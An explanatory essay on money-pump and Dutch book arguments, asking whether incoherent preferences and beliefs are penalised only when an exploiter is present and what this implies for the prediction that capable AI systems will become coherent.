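# Does incoherence get punished only when someone is trying to exploit it?

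## What is incoherence, and how can someone profit from it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Applying the theory requires knowing the agent's preferences (which of two options it would take) and its degrees of belief (how confident it is that a claim is true, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true).

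An agent is coherent if its preferences and degrees of belief are consistent in a way that lets an observer describe its choices as maximizing expected utility (explained below). According to two old families of argument, money-pump arguments and Dutch book arguments, incoherence is a flaw because a clever trader or bookmaker could offer an incoherent agent a series of deals, each of which it would accept, and profit whatever happens. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since predicted that capable AI systems will tend toward coherence because incoherent ones lose. Whether this prediction follows depends a good deal on whether anyone is there to offer the deals.

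Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Half of 10 minus half of 4 is 3, so the bet is worth £3 on average. Money isn't all that agents care about, though, and they rarely know the true chances. So the theory puts utilities (numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome) in place of the pounds, and the agent's own degrees of belief in place of the chances:

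EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

Here *a* is the act and *s* ranges over the ways the world might be. Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in *s*, and U(s, a) is the utility of the outcome if the agent does *a* and *s* is true. The agent doesn't have to calculate this sum, as long as it behaves as if it did.

### The fruit trader

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and will pay one cent to swap any fruit for one it likes better. (AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the same fruit.) The agent starts with an apple. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and a cent, and it agrees because it prefers quinces to apples. He then offers a pear for the quince and a cent, and it agrees again. Finally, he offers the apple back for the pear and a cent, and it agrees because it prefers apples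 to pears.

The agent now holds the apple it began with and is three cents poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle, and a hundred cycles would cost the agent $3. This is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free.

Circular preferences are less outlandish than the fruit example makes them seem. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, and who takes the smaller amount when the taste is the same. But this person can taste the difference between one lump and three, and likes the sweeter cup. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

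Gustafsson grants that the pump, as described, only works on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the agent knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the end. Once it holds the pear, it will pay to get the apple back, so accepting the pear means ending up with the apple and three cents less. It would rather stop at the quince. It therefore makes the first swap and refuses the second, having paid one cent for a fruit it prefers to the apple.

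The trader can also exploit this more careful agent with a different series of offers, which he announces at the start. He will first offer to leave for one cent. If the agent refuses, he will offer a pear for its apple at no charge, and if it refuses that too, a quince for the apple. He will stop as soon as the agent accepts an offer. The agent again reasons backward. It would accept the quince, so refusing the pear would leave it with the quince. It prefers the pear, so it would accept that. Its first choice is therefore between paying a cent to keep the apple and ending up with the pear. It prefers the apple by more than a cent, so it pays, even though it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

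### Two bets at 51 cents

The equivalent of a money pump for beliefs is a Dutch book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. The argument links an agent's beliefs to the prices it considers fair. If an agent believes a claim to degree 0.7, it regards 70 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and it should be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.

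A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an agent that believes a claim to degree 0.51 and also believes its denial to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells the agent a $1 bet on the claim for 51 cents and a $1 bet on the denial for another 51 cents. Exactly one of the bets must win, so the agent pays $1.02, gets back $1, and loses two cents whether or not the claim is true. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own degrees of belief but together guarantee it a loss. If both degrees of belief had been 0.49, the bookmaker would have bought the two bets from the agent for 98 cents and collected $1.

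The values 0.51 and 0.51 break the rules of probability. These rules require every degree of belief to be between 0 and 1, logical truths to have the value 1, and the value of "A or B" to equal the sum of the values of A and B when A and B cannot both be true. According to the Dutch book theorem, whenever an agent's betting prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. R. S. Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if the prices obey the rules, no such set exists (given some restrictions on which bets count). Without the converse, obeying the rules might not protect an agent from a sure loss.

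An agent can also lose money because of how it plans to change its mind. Suppose it thinks a claim S has a probability of 0.5 if another claim T is true, but would raise its belief in S to 0.6 on learning T. The bookmaker first pays the agent 50 cents for a $1 bet on S that is called off if T is false. If T is true, he sells the bet back for 60 cents, so the agent loses ten cents whether or not S is true. By adding a small side bet on T, the bookmaker can make the agent lose two cents in every case, even if T is false.

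### The four axioms

Dutch books only constrain beliefs, as *There are no coherence theorems* points out. For preferences the standard requirements are four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B after someone mixes the same chance of some third option into both.
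- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A were high enough, and would keep B if the chance of C were high enough.

Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) will act as if it were maximizing expected utility. The fruit trader's customer violates transitivity. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for the first three axioms and what is "almost" one for continuity.

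The money pump for independence exploits preferences that look reasonable. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million. It also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since it might get nothing either way and may as well try for the bigger prize. But the second choice is between the same two options as the first, each with a one-in-three risk of nothing added. Now suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it a two-in-three chance to toss a coin for $3 million. A trader says that if the agent gets to toss the coin, he will offer it a sure $1 million instead. The agent knows it would accept, so keeping the ticket now amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It likes that less than the original ticket, so it will pay the trader a small fee now to rule out the later offer. It could have got the same result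 for free by turning the later offer down.

Violating continuity, by contrast, does not guarantee a loss. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one but will not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the extra bar. Such a person will pay a penny to remove a 10 percent risk of death, and also a penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. That may be excessive, but each payment does reduce the risk of death.

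Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also have critics. Elliott Thornley, for example, denies that the argument for completeness carries over to AI systems.

### Dominated, exploitable, exploited

When the fruit trader walks off with three cents, several things have happened at once, and they need not go together.

An agent makes a dominated choice when another available course of action was certain to leave it better off by its own preferences. For example, it might end up with the apple and three cents less when it could have had the apple and kept the three cents. An agent is exploitable when some possible series of offers would lead it to a sure loss. This depends only on its preferences and beliefs, so an agent can be exploitable even if it never meets anyone. It is exploited only when an actual counterparty (whoever is on the other side of a trade, bet, negotiation or game) makes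 the offers and keeps the proceeds. An exploiter is a counterparty that searches for another agent's weaknesses and acts to profit from them.

In one of Gustafsson's set-ups, the agent makes a dominated choice, but no one can reliably profit from it. Put in terms of fruit, the agent picks one of three doors. Behind the first, it can have an apple for a cent or a pear for free; behind the second, a pear for a cent or a quince for free; behind the third, a quince for a cent or an apple for free. Because its tastes are circular, it will pay the cent whichever door it picks, for a fruit that was free behind another door. But if the agent came in with an apple, a trader may have to give up a quince to earn that cent, and the agent may leave with something it likes better than what it brought.

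"Exploit" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, exploiting an agent means profiting from inconsistencies in its preferences or beliefs without deceiving or coercing it, as the trader and the bookmaker do. In the broad sense, it means profiting at the agent's expense by any means, including deception, better information, bargaining power or threats. Bales observes that most of what people call exploitation in ordinary life is only of the broad kind. For example, fraudsters give their victims false information, and investors profit from knowing the stock market better than the people they trade with. A perfectly coherent victim would be no safer from either. An AI agent that loses money to a sharper counterparty has therefore not necessarily lost it through incoherence.

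### From money pumps to machines

The argument about AI goes back to Omohundro (2008), who held that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to act roughly as economic theory says a rational agent would. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea, for instance in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Bales has since reconstructed it as an explicit argument, in order to criticize it. It has two main premises, which he calls Exploitability and Avoidance:

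- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms there is an argument showing that a series of trades can lead any agent that violates it to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with cognitive abilities at least roughly comparable to a human's, will not be exploitable in this way.

If both are true, such systems will satisfy the axioms and so behave as if they maximized expected utility. Bales adds a premise, which he calls Informativeness, that knowing this would help people predict what the systems will do. Without this premise, the conclusion might be correct but useless.

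Exploitability fails as stated, since nobody has produced a true money pump for continuity. Bales doesn't think this is fatal, because one could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and use a looser mathematical model. More depends on Avoidance. The argument for it is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, users and investors will drop the less competent ones, and AI will help to improve later AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove exploitability. Bales grants that there would be some pressure in this direction, but he doubts that the benefits of full immunity would outweigh its drawbacks.

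AI Impacts lists the conditions under which "coherence pressure" would change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The prospect of loss must also motivate it to become coherent, since it might instead conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was a good one. And the realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem.

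That last condition depends on exploiters. On one view, an agent is under pressure to be coherent only where there are exploiters, since otherwise nobody takes advantage of its inconsistency. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, already makes the core point that an agent others could exploit in theory may not be exploited much in practice. Bales develops this further, arguing that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefits. He adds that for exploitation to become likely, other agents would probably have to know the system's preferences, and some of them would have to want to take advantage and be in a position to do it. If an AI system had circular preferences about some rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral could exploit them.

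An incoherent agent can lose even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Bales notes in a footnote that ordinary events can happen to present an agent with the wrong choices in the wrong order. He thinks that this justifies only a limited immunity, of a sort likely to arise naturally. An adversary is a bigger threat because it could target any inconsistency the agent has.

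## Does the argument for coherence fail if no bookie is around?

Philosophers were already arguing in the 1970s, mainly about Dutch books, over whether anyone needs to fear an adversary who would exploit incoherence. The main defense of the Dutch book argument came to be that the bookie doesn't matter. That defense may well succeed as philosophy, but it is much less useful for predicting which agents will survive.

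### The four premises

In a survey called *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek sets out the standard version roughly as follows:

1. Your degrees of belief match your betting prices.
2. If your betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book.
3. If such a set exists, you are susceptible to a loss at the hands of a bookie, whatever happens.
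4. If you are susceptible to such a loss, you are irrational.

It follows that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is irrational.

The second premise, the Dutch book theorem, would be true in a world without bookies, since it only concerns which bets are possible. The third premise introduces the bookie. Hájek points out that the bookie needn't be cunning or hostile, because a fool or a kindly benefactor could sell the agent the wrong pair of bets by accident. But someone has to offer the bets, and the agent has to take them.

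The argument depends heavily on what "susceptible" means. If it means only that some possible bookie could inflict the loss, the third premise is true even of a hermit, but it is hard to see why being susceptible is irrational. If it means that the agent is in real danger, the fourth premise is more plausible, but the third is false of most agents. Hájek compares the argument to a warning about Venice. Staying away from Venice rules out a painful death there, but that is hardly a reason to stay away, since a sensible traveler would ask how likely such a death is and how much the trip is worth.

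The first premise, which links beliefs to bets, also has problems. The blog post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) considers six ways to understand this link. On the strictest, an agent cannot have the belief and refuse the bet. On the loosest, the belief only gives the agent a reason to bet, which other reasons can defeat. The post argues that none of the six makes all the premises true.

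There may even be incoherent agents that no bookie could exploit. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew, 2018) discusses an objection by Brian Hedden, with the example of Cináed, who is 60 percent confident that it will rain and 20 percent confident that it won't. Someone offers Cináed £65 for a bet on which he must pay out £100 if it rains. By the first premise, his price for this bet is £60, so he should sell. But Hedden thinks he should weigh the outcomes by his own degrees of belief. He would lose £35 if it rains and gain £65 if it doesn't, so the weighted sum is 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −£8, and he declines. Hedden found incoherent degrees of belief for which an agent that chooses this way will never accept a Dutch book.

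### Rare bookies and declined bets

The best-known objection is that, even if beliefs are linked to prices, an incoherent person is unlikely to meet a bettor cunning enough to exploit them. Henry Kyburg raised it in 1978, and Brian Skyrms's *Coherence* (1987) lists him among the critics who did so, along with Hilary Putnam, Clark Glymour, and Charles Chihara and Ralph Kennedy. David Lewis, quoted in Schwarz's *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, said that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". But Lewis also used a Dutch book argument himself, in a 1972 course handout later published as *Why conditionalize?*, to show that an agent can lose money through the way it plans to change its mind.

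A bookie must know the agent's prices, want its money, and be ready to take whichever side of each bet the scheme requires. He may also need to know mathematical truths that nobody has proved. Suppose an agent is 90 percent confident of such a truth. It would sell a $1 bet on it for 90 cents and be certain to lose ten cents, but no bookie could know that he should buy. Kennedy and Chihara made this point in 1979.

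Even if a capable bookie turns up, the agent can decline to bet. A defender might reply that a rational agent takes every bet it considers fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this premise is false. In 1976 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to avoid the problem by starting with agents that are forced to bet. Such an agent must post a price for each bet, and an opponent then chooses the agent's side and the stake. They argued that incoherence is irrational for these agents, and that the same is true for everyone else.

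Even when forced to bet, an incoherent agent is certain to lose only if the opponent is trying to make as much money as possible and makes no mistakes. Otherwise, the opponent might miss the opportunity or pick the sides that give the agent a sure gain. An agent forced to bet against an opponent who meets both conditions should post coherent prices, because incoherent ones could bankrupt it.

But an agent can post coherent prices without having coherent beliefs. Suppose it must post a price on a statement that it knows is either logically true or logically false, but it can't tell which. If it posts 50 cents, an opponent who knows the answer is sure to profit. If it posts $1 or $0, it has a chance of being right. Its evidence may still support a middling degree of belief, so it could reasonably post a price that differs from its degree of belief.

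An agent can also avoid a Dutch book by refusing one of the bets. Consider the agent from the previous section that believes a claim and its denial to degree 0.51 each. After buying the first bet, it can work out that buying the second would guarantee a loss, so it refuses and keeps both degrees of belief unchanged.

Philosophers disagree more about whether foresight also works when the bets are spread over time. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that an agent who looks ahead can avoid a sure loss. Skyrms replied with a scheme in which the bookie makes such an agent lose anyway. Maher answered that accepting a sure loss isn't always irrational, whereas choosing a dominated act is. For instance, an agent may sensibly accept a sure loss of a penny if the alternative is a 99.9 percent chance of losing a million dollars.

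Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, agrees with Skyrms that looking ahead is not enough, but he thinks another defense works. An agent that is competent at logic and mathematics and wants to be better off is exploitable only if it decides on each offer separately. If it makes a single choice among all the combinations of present and future offers, it will never choose one that is sure to lose. So Rabinowicz reads the arguments as advice to be coherent if you are going to make decisions one at a time. Separate decisions are easy to avoid when the offers all arrive together, but much harder to avoid over months or years, when an agent may be unable to bind its later self.

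### The bookie as a dramatic device

The main reply to the critics is that the bookie only illustrates the argument. This reply goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926). Ramsey wrote that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were worded, and he called this absurd. He mentioned only afterward that a cunning bettor could take advantage of such a person.

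Skyrms illustrates the idea with a bookie who is himself the victim. The bookie puts a value of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and the same value on a matching contract for another horse, Molly. But he puts a value of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer can therefore buy the two single-horse contracts from him for two ounces and sell him the either-horse contract for four. The customer gains two ounces whatever happens, because if one of the horses wins, the pound he collects covers the pound he owes, and if neither wins, nobody owes anything.

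Skyrms treats the customer's profit as only a symptom of inconsistency. The two single-horse contracts together pay exactly what the either-horse contract pays, so the bookie has put two prices on the same thing, even if no customer ever comes in.

According to Skyrms, a theory of how to post odds would have to consider which customers are likely to come, and a bookie would sometimes do well to post incoherent odds. In an extreme case, his only customer might always trade the wrong way round and lose money to him. Skyrms thinks it is a mistake to mix this inquiry with the argument for coherence and use the threat of a cunning bettor to scare people into obeying the laws of probability.

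Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the defect "divided-mind inconsistency". An agent has this defect when it gives two different values to the same option at the same time and those values guide its choices. According to Armendt, the problem is not that such agents are bound to suffer. He grants that the flaw might be minor, and that a large enough reward for being inconsistent could outweigh it.

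It isn't clear that every incoherent agent has this flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and is less than certain that it is true. This person breaks the rule that logical truths get the value 1, but seems to have given the claim only one value. Even Stewball's bookie might object, as Frederic Schick did, that a pair of contracts need not be worth the sum of its parts. Skyrms responds by measuring the payoffs in utility instead of gold.

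David Christensen thinks the reply still puts the defect in the wrong place. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), he imagines agents that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them considered a claim P more likely than "P or Q", its beliefs would surely be defective. Yet it can't value any option inconsistently, since it doesn't value anything.

Christensen's own version doesn't assume that agents bet, or want to. He says that a degree of belief "sanctions" certain odds as fair, meaning that it would justify the agent in judging them fair, other things being equal. Being two-thirds confident of something sanctions a bet at 2 to 1. If someone could work out by reasoning alone how to turn a set of odds into a sure loss, something is wrong with those odds. If one set of beliefs sanctions all of them, something is wrong with the beliefs too. Christensen offers this as support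 for the laws of probability but concedes that it is not a conclusive proof.

Maher criticized this argument in 1997, along with a similar one by Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who treated degrees of belief as judgments about which bets are fair. Howson and Urbach wanted to explain fairness as neither side having an advantage, without mentioning what anyone prefers. Maher argued that this can't be done. For example, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking home. Whether the pair is fair to him depends on what he wants the money for, which is the kind of practical consideration that Howson and Urbach tried to remove.

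Christensen responded in 2004 by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who want only money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, the same beliefs are defective in everyone. Maher published a critique of this version too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a simple agent's defect is the combination of its beliefs with its love of money, and that the same beliefs might be harmless in an agent that wants other things. They might even be useful to a simple agent if it lived among bookies who always took the losing side.

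### Sure gains

That last possibility comes from Hájek, who calls it a Czech book. Whenever an agent's prices allow a sure loss, they also allow a sure gain, because someone can offer the same bets in the opposite direction. The agent with two degrees of belief of 0.51 will pay $1.02 for a pair of bets worth $1, but it will also sell that pair for $1.02 and gain two cents. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

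Hájek's remedy is to restate the argument so that agents accept bets they consider favorable as well as those they consider fair. Coherent agents can then have sure gains too. An agent that believes a claim and its denial to degree 0.5 each will buy a $1 bet on each for 49 cents, paying 98 cents for a certain dollar. But a coherent agent will never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Each bet it accepts has an expected value of zero or more by its own probabilities, so the whole set does too (taking money as the measure of value), whereas a sure loss has an expected value below zero. Incoherent agents are open to sure losses as well as sure gains.

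This repairs the argument for coherence, but it doesn't settle how much incoherent agents will lose. If an agent received offers at its own prices and chance decided which side it took, its gains would tend to cancel its losses. They stop canceling when a counterparty who wants to profit chooses the side.

### A norm and a selection pressure

A norm of rationality is a standard for judging an agent's beliefs or choices, and it can apply even when violating it has no consequences. A selection pressure makes agents with some trait less common by causing them to lose money, users or influence. Hájek retells Christensen's example of punishment without a norm, in which a "Bayesian Thought Police" tortures everyone who violates the laws of probability. People would have an excellent reason to obey, but the torture wouldn't show that their beliefs had been defective. In the opposite case, an incoherent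 agent never meets a bookie, so it goes unpunished even though its beliefs may well be defective.

In a recent defense of the norm, Schwarz imagines, for any incoherent agent, a counterpart with exactly the same beliefs that cares only about the money it will make on the deal in front of it. A bookie offers the counterpart every bet in a Dutch book, and it ends up with a sure loss that it could have avoided. Schwarz argues that since neither its desires nor its way of choosing was at fault, its beliefs must have been, and the original agent has the same beliefs. He has some doubts about calling the counterpart irrational, since it was never trying to protect its total wealth. But even if the argument works, only the imaginary counterpart loses money, not the original agent.

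Pettigrew argues against incoherence without using a bookie. He considers an agent that distinguishes three ways the world might be and must choose between two options. Option A is worth 78, 77 or 77 to it in the three cases, and option B is worth 74, 74 or 75, so A is better in every case. The agent has degree of belief 0.7 in the first possibility and 0 in "the second or the third", but 0.8 in "the first or the second" and 0 in the third. It therefore values A at 0.7 × 78 = 54.6 and B at 0.8 × 74 = 59.2, and it picks B. Pettigrew proves that almost every kind of incoherence leads to some mistake like this. The only exception is an agent whose degrees of belief are all too low by the same factor. The proof establishes only that such a pair of options exists, and how often an agent will have to choose between them is an empirical question.

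When supporters of the prediction that capable AI systems will become coherent base it on competition and loss, they are making a claim about selection. Bales's premise of Avoidance, for instance, depends on developers and users getting rid of systems that do badly. They can do that only if the systems actually do badly, so a critic can fairly ask where the exploiters are. Anyone who replies that the bookie was only a dramatic device gives up the claim that incoherent systems will be removed because of their losses.

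The pressure on an agent to be coherent depends on how often it meets exploiters and how much they take, and the Dutch book theorem holds whatever those numbers are. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 deals a year and loses $3 each time it is exploited. If one counterparty in 100,000 is able and willing to exploit it, incoherence costs the agent about 30 cents a year, and almost any effort to remove the inconsistency would cost more. If one in ten is, the agent loses about $3,000 a year.

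An agent might also become coherent without losing anything, because it notices that it has given one option two different values and wants to correct the mistake. That is a reasonable prediction about a reflective agent, but it depends on what the agent notices and cares about, not on competition. Heavy losses wouldn't necessarily make an agent's beliefs coherent either. They would put pressure on the prices it posts and the offers it accepts, and the agent could respond by declining more bets without changing its beliefs.

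## What does incoherence cost when nobody is looking for it?

An agent can lose through incoherence without any counterparty, because its own choices can waste what it has. *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the text of a talk by Omohundro, defines exploitation broadly enough to include this: a system is exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. His best-known case is someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The fares go to the drivers, but nobody benefits from the time lost in traffic.

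### The hospital budget

The strongest case that incoherence does harm even without an adversary is in Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital. In his example, Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million. He wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money for its own sake. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000, which will save three lives, or a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy for $1 million, which will save one. Training the nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and should save 100.

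Suppose Robert pays $1 million for the transplant, which saves one person, and turns down ten dialysis machines that would have saved three people each for the same total price. He acts as if a life is worth at least $1 million when he buys the transplant but less than about $33,000 when he refuses the machines, and no single price fits both decisions. His inconsistency means he saves 29 fewer people than he could have with the same money, without anyone exploiting him.

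Yudkowsky's general claim is that if no single price per life fits Robert's decisions, Robert could save more lives by spending the same money differently. The claim only covers options that are small relative to the budget, because Robert can't afford an option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million, even though it is excellent value. Robert also doesn't need to have a price in mind, as long as his choices fit one.

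The argument still works if Robert values some lives more than others. Suppose he gives up eight elderly patients to save two children, and elsewhere gives up one child to save two elderly patients. If he makes the second trade twice, the same number of children survive as if he had made no trades, but four more elderly patients die.

Actual health spending seems to involve this kind of waste. Tammy Tengs, in a 1997 report for the NCPA, an American think tank, looked at 185 life-saving programs that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. She calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective programs first would have saved 1,230,000 years. For example, screening black newborns for sickle cell anemia cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants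 to the screening would have saved another 192 years of life annually.

These totals are probably too high. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objects that much of the money was never being spent, so it could not have been redirected. The study included 90 environmental measures, of which the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented only 11. Tengs said that the study assumed zero implementation for 20 of the 185 programs, so it must have counted spending on at least 59 of the 79 environmental measures that were never in force. The United States is also not a single agent. Hospitals, companies and agencies spend from separate budgets, and each could be consistent even if the total spending is wasteful.

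England's National Health Service (NHS) is closer to being one agent with one budget. According to LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* (2024), new drugs approved between 2000 and 2020 provided 3.75 million additional years of full health for £75 billion (£20,000 each), and existing services could have provided about 5 million for the same money (£15,000 each). The NHS also uses several prices for a year of full health at once. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* describes how the body that approves drugs for the NHS normally accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of full health, but accepts up to £100,000 or even £300,000 for highly specialized treatments.

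Some of these differences may be deliberate. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* points out that the approval body also gives weight to fairness, but finds that the body's several ideas of fairness are in tension. The size of the loss is also uncertain. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists estimates of what a year of full health from existing services costs, all from one core group of researchers, ranging from £5,000 to about £18,000. Even the highest is below the normal limit for new drugs.

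The NHS buys its drugs from companies that know roughly what it will pay. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals* gives an example in which, when the NHS accepts a price above £50,000 per year of full health, the manufacturer takes more than the drug's value and the population ends up less healthy.

Still, Robert's case shows how incoherence could be selected against even when nobody exploits it. If developers gave two AI systems the same budget and one saved 30 lives while the other saved only one, they would keep the system that saved 30. This selection only affects choices that somebody tests, and only if the waste is large enough to notice.

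### One circle among a hundred goods

Robert's inconsistency is harmful because the conflicting options are on the same list and compete for the same money. Circular preferences may do much less harm, since the agent loses only if it happens to receive offers that lead it around the cycle.

Suppose an agent ranks 100 goods consistently, except for three that it prefers in a circle, like the apple, pear and quince. It holds one good at a time and pays one cent to swap it for any offered good it prefers. Each offer is equally likely to be any of the other 99 goods.

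If the circle is at the top of the ranking and the agent holds one of its three goods, the agent will accept only one of the 99 offers, the next good in the circle. It therefore loses a cent once in 99 offers on average, or about ten cents in 1,000 offers. An exploiter who knows about the circle makes that offer every time and takes $10 in 1,000 offers.

Now suppose 48 goods rank above the circle. The agent will accept 49 of the 99 possible offers, which are the 48 better goods and the next one in the circle. As soon as it gets one of the 48, it has left the circle for good. (It pays a cent for that swap too, but gets something it prefers.) The chance that its first swap is around the circle is 1/49, the chance that its first two are is 1/49², and so on. Its expected loss is

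1/49 + 1/49² + 1/49³ + … = 1/48 of a cent

in total, however many offers follow. An agent that started with something worse than the circle would lose even less, because it would have only a 3 in 51 chance of ever holding one of the three goods.

The exploiter never offers any of the 48 better goods. As long as nobody else does, he still takes $10 in 1,000 offers, 48,000 times the amount lost by chance.

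He has to find the circle first. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of goods, so he needs at most that many comparisons. He needs fewer than 700 if he first sorts the goods into a list in which the agent prefers each to the next, then compares each good with the one two places below it. If every comparison cost him a cent, he would need up to 4,950 offers to recover the cost of the full search, and fewer than 700 to recover the cost of the quicker one.

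Because of this difference, Bales thinks chance losses justify only limited immunity. If offers come at random, the agent has some reason to remove a circle at the top of its ranking and almost none to remove one in the middle. An exploiter can make the agent lose equally from both. Since the agent can't know which inconsistency the exploiter will find, it would have to remove all of them to be safe.

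Offers in real life don't come at random. A hospital faces the same kinds of decision every year, so inconsistencies in an agent's routine, high-stakes choices can do serious harm even if nobody is exploiting them. Inconsistencies in its other choices will rarely be exposed by chance. *AI prediction case study 5* observes that people buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but don't usually lose money to the same blatant trick again and again. An AI system that could keep its losses that small would be under little pressure to become fully rational.

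### Boards that vote in circles

Bales also points to successful organizations that are exploitable in theory. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
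| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a board of three, Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose plan X over plan Y. Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. The board would therefore vote to replace any plan with one of the others. Something similar can happen in a democracy, where one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X.

Companies compete hard, so if circular preferences were very harmful, we might expect majority voting to have disappeared. Bales tentatively suggests that either being exploitable does little harm or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. His argument is in some ways weaker than it looks.

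Circular votes may be uncommon. If three directors each ranked three plans at random, their votes would form a circle in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, about 6 percent, and real directors probably agree more than that. A board can also refuse to reopen a decision, which stops the cycle without changing anyone's preferences. Boards can therefore survive even if circular preferences are dangerous to an agent that always has them and accepts every offer.

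An outsider would also find it hard to control what a board votes on, but the chair can do so more easily. If the chair wants Z, the board can vote first on X against Y, which X wins, and then on X against Z, which Z wins. Starting with Y against Z makes X the final winner, and starting with Z against X makes it Y. So the chair can get any of the three plans by choosing the order of the votes, as long as the directors vote sincerely. No money has to leave the company, and competition between companies might never reveal what happened.

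The example shows that an organization can be exploitable for a long time and still do well, but we can't infer from it how boards would do if outsiders could see every director's ranking and put motions to a vote.

### The price of being coherent

An agent that wants to remove all of its inconsistencies has to find them first, and this may be impossible. Yudkowsky says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. The example above had only 4,950 pairs to check, but an agent that cares about combinations of goods has to rank 2¹⁰⁰ bundles, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion bundles a second would need about 40 trillion years to look at each one once.

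Bales notes that an agent can make the problem manageable by describing the world more coarsely, though it will then miss details that matter. The effort of perfecting an agent's preferences might also do more good elsewhere. For example, if an AI system is losing money to investors who understand the stock market better, its developers would do better to teach it about finance.

A system with circular preferences may even have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose it has the same preferences as the fruit trader's customer, and it breaks the circle by making its successor prefer apples to quinces. The successor will then pay a cent to swap a quince for an apple. The original system prefers quinces to apples, so it would see this as paying to be worse off.

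Coherence can also make decisions worse. Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, gives the example of someone choosing between three cars. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is coherent, but would give up three stars to save a dollar. A more sensible buyer takes the safer car unless the other is at least $1,000 cheaper. This better rule produces circular preferences, because the buyer picks A over B and B over C for safety, but C over A to save $1,200.

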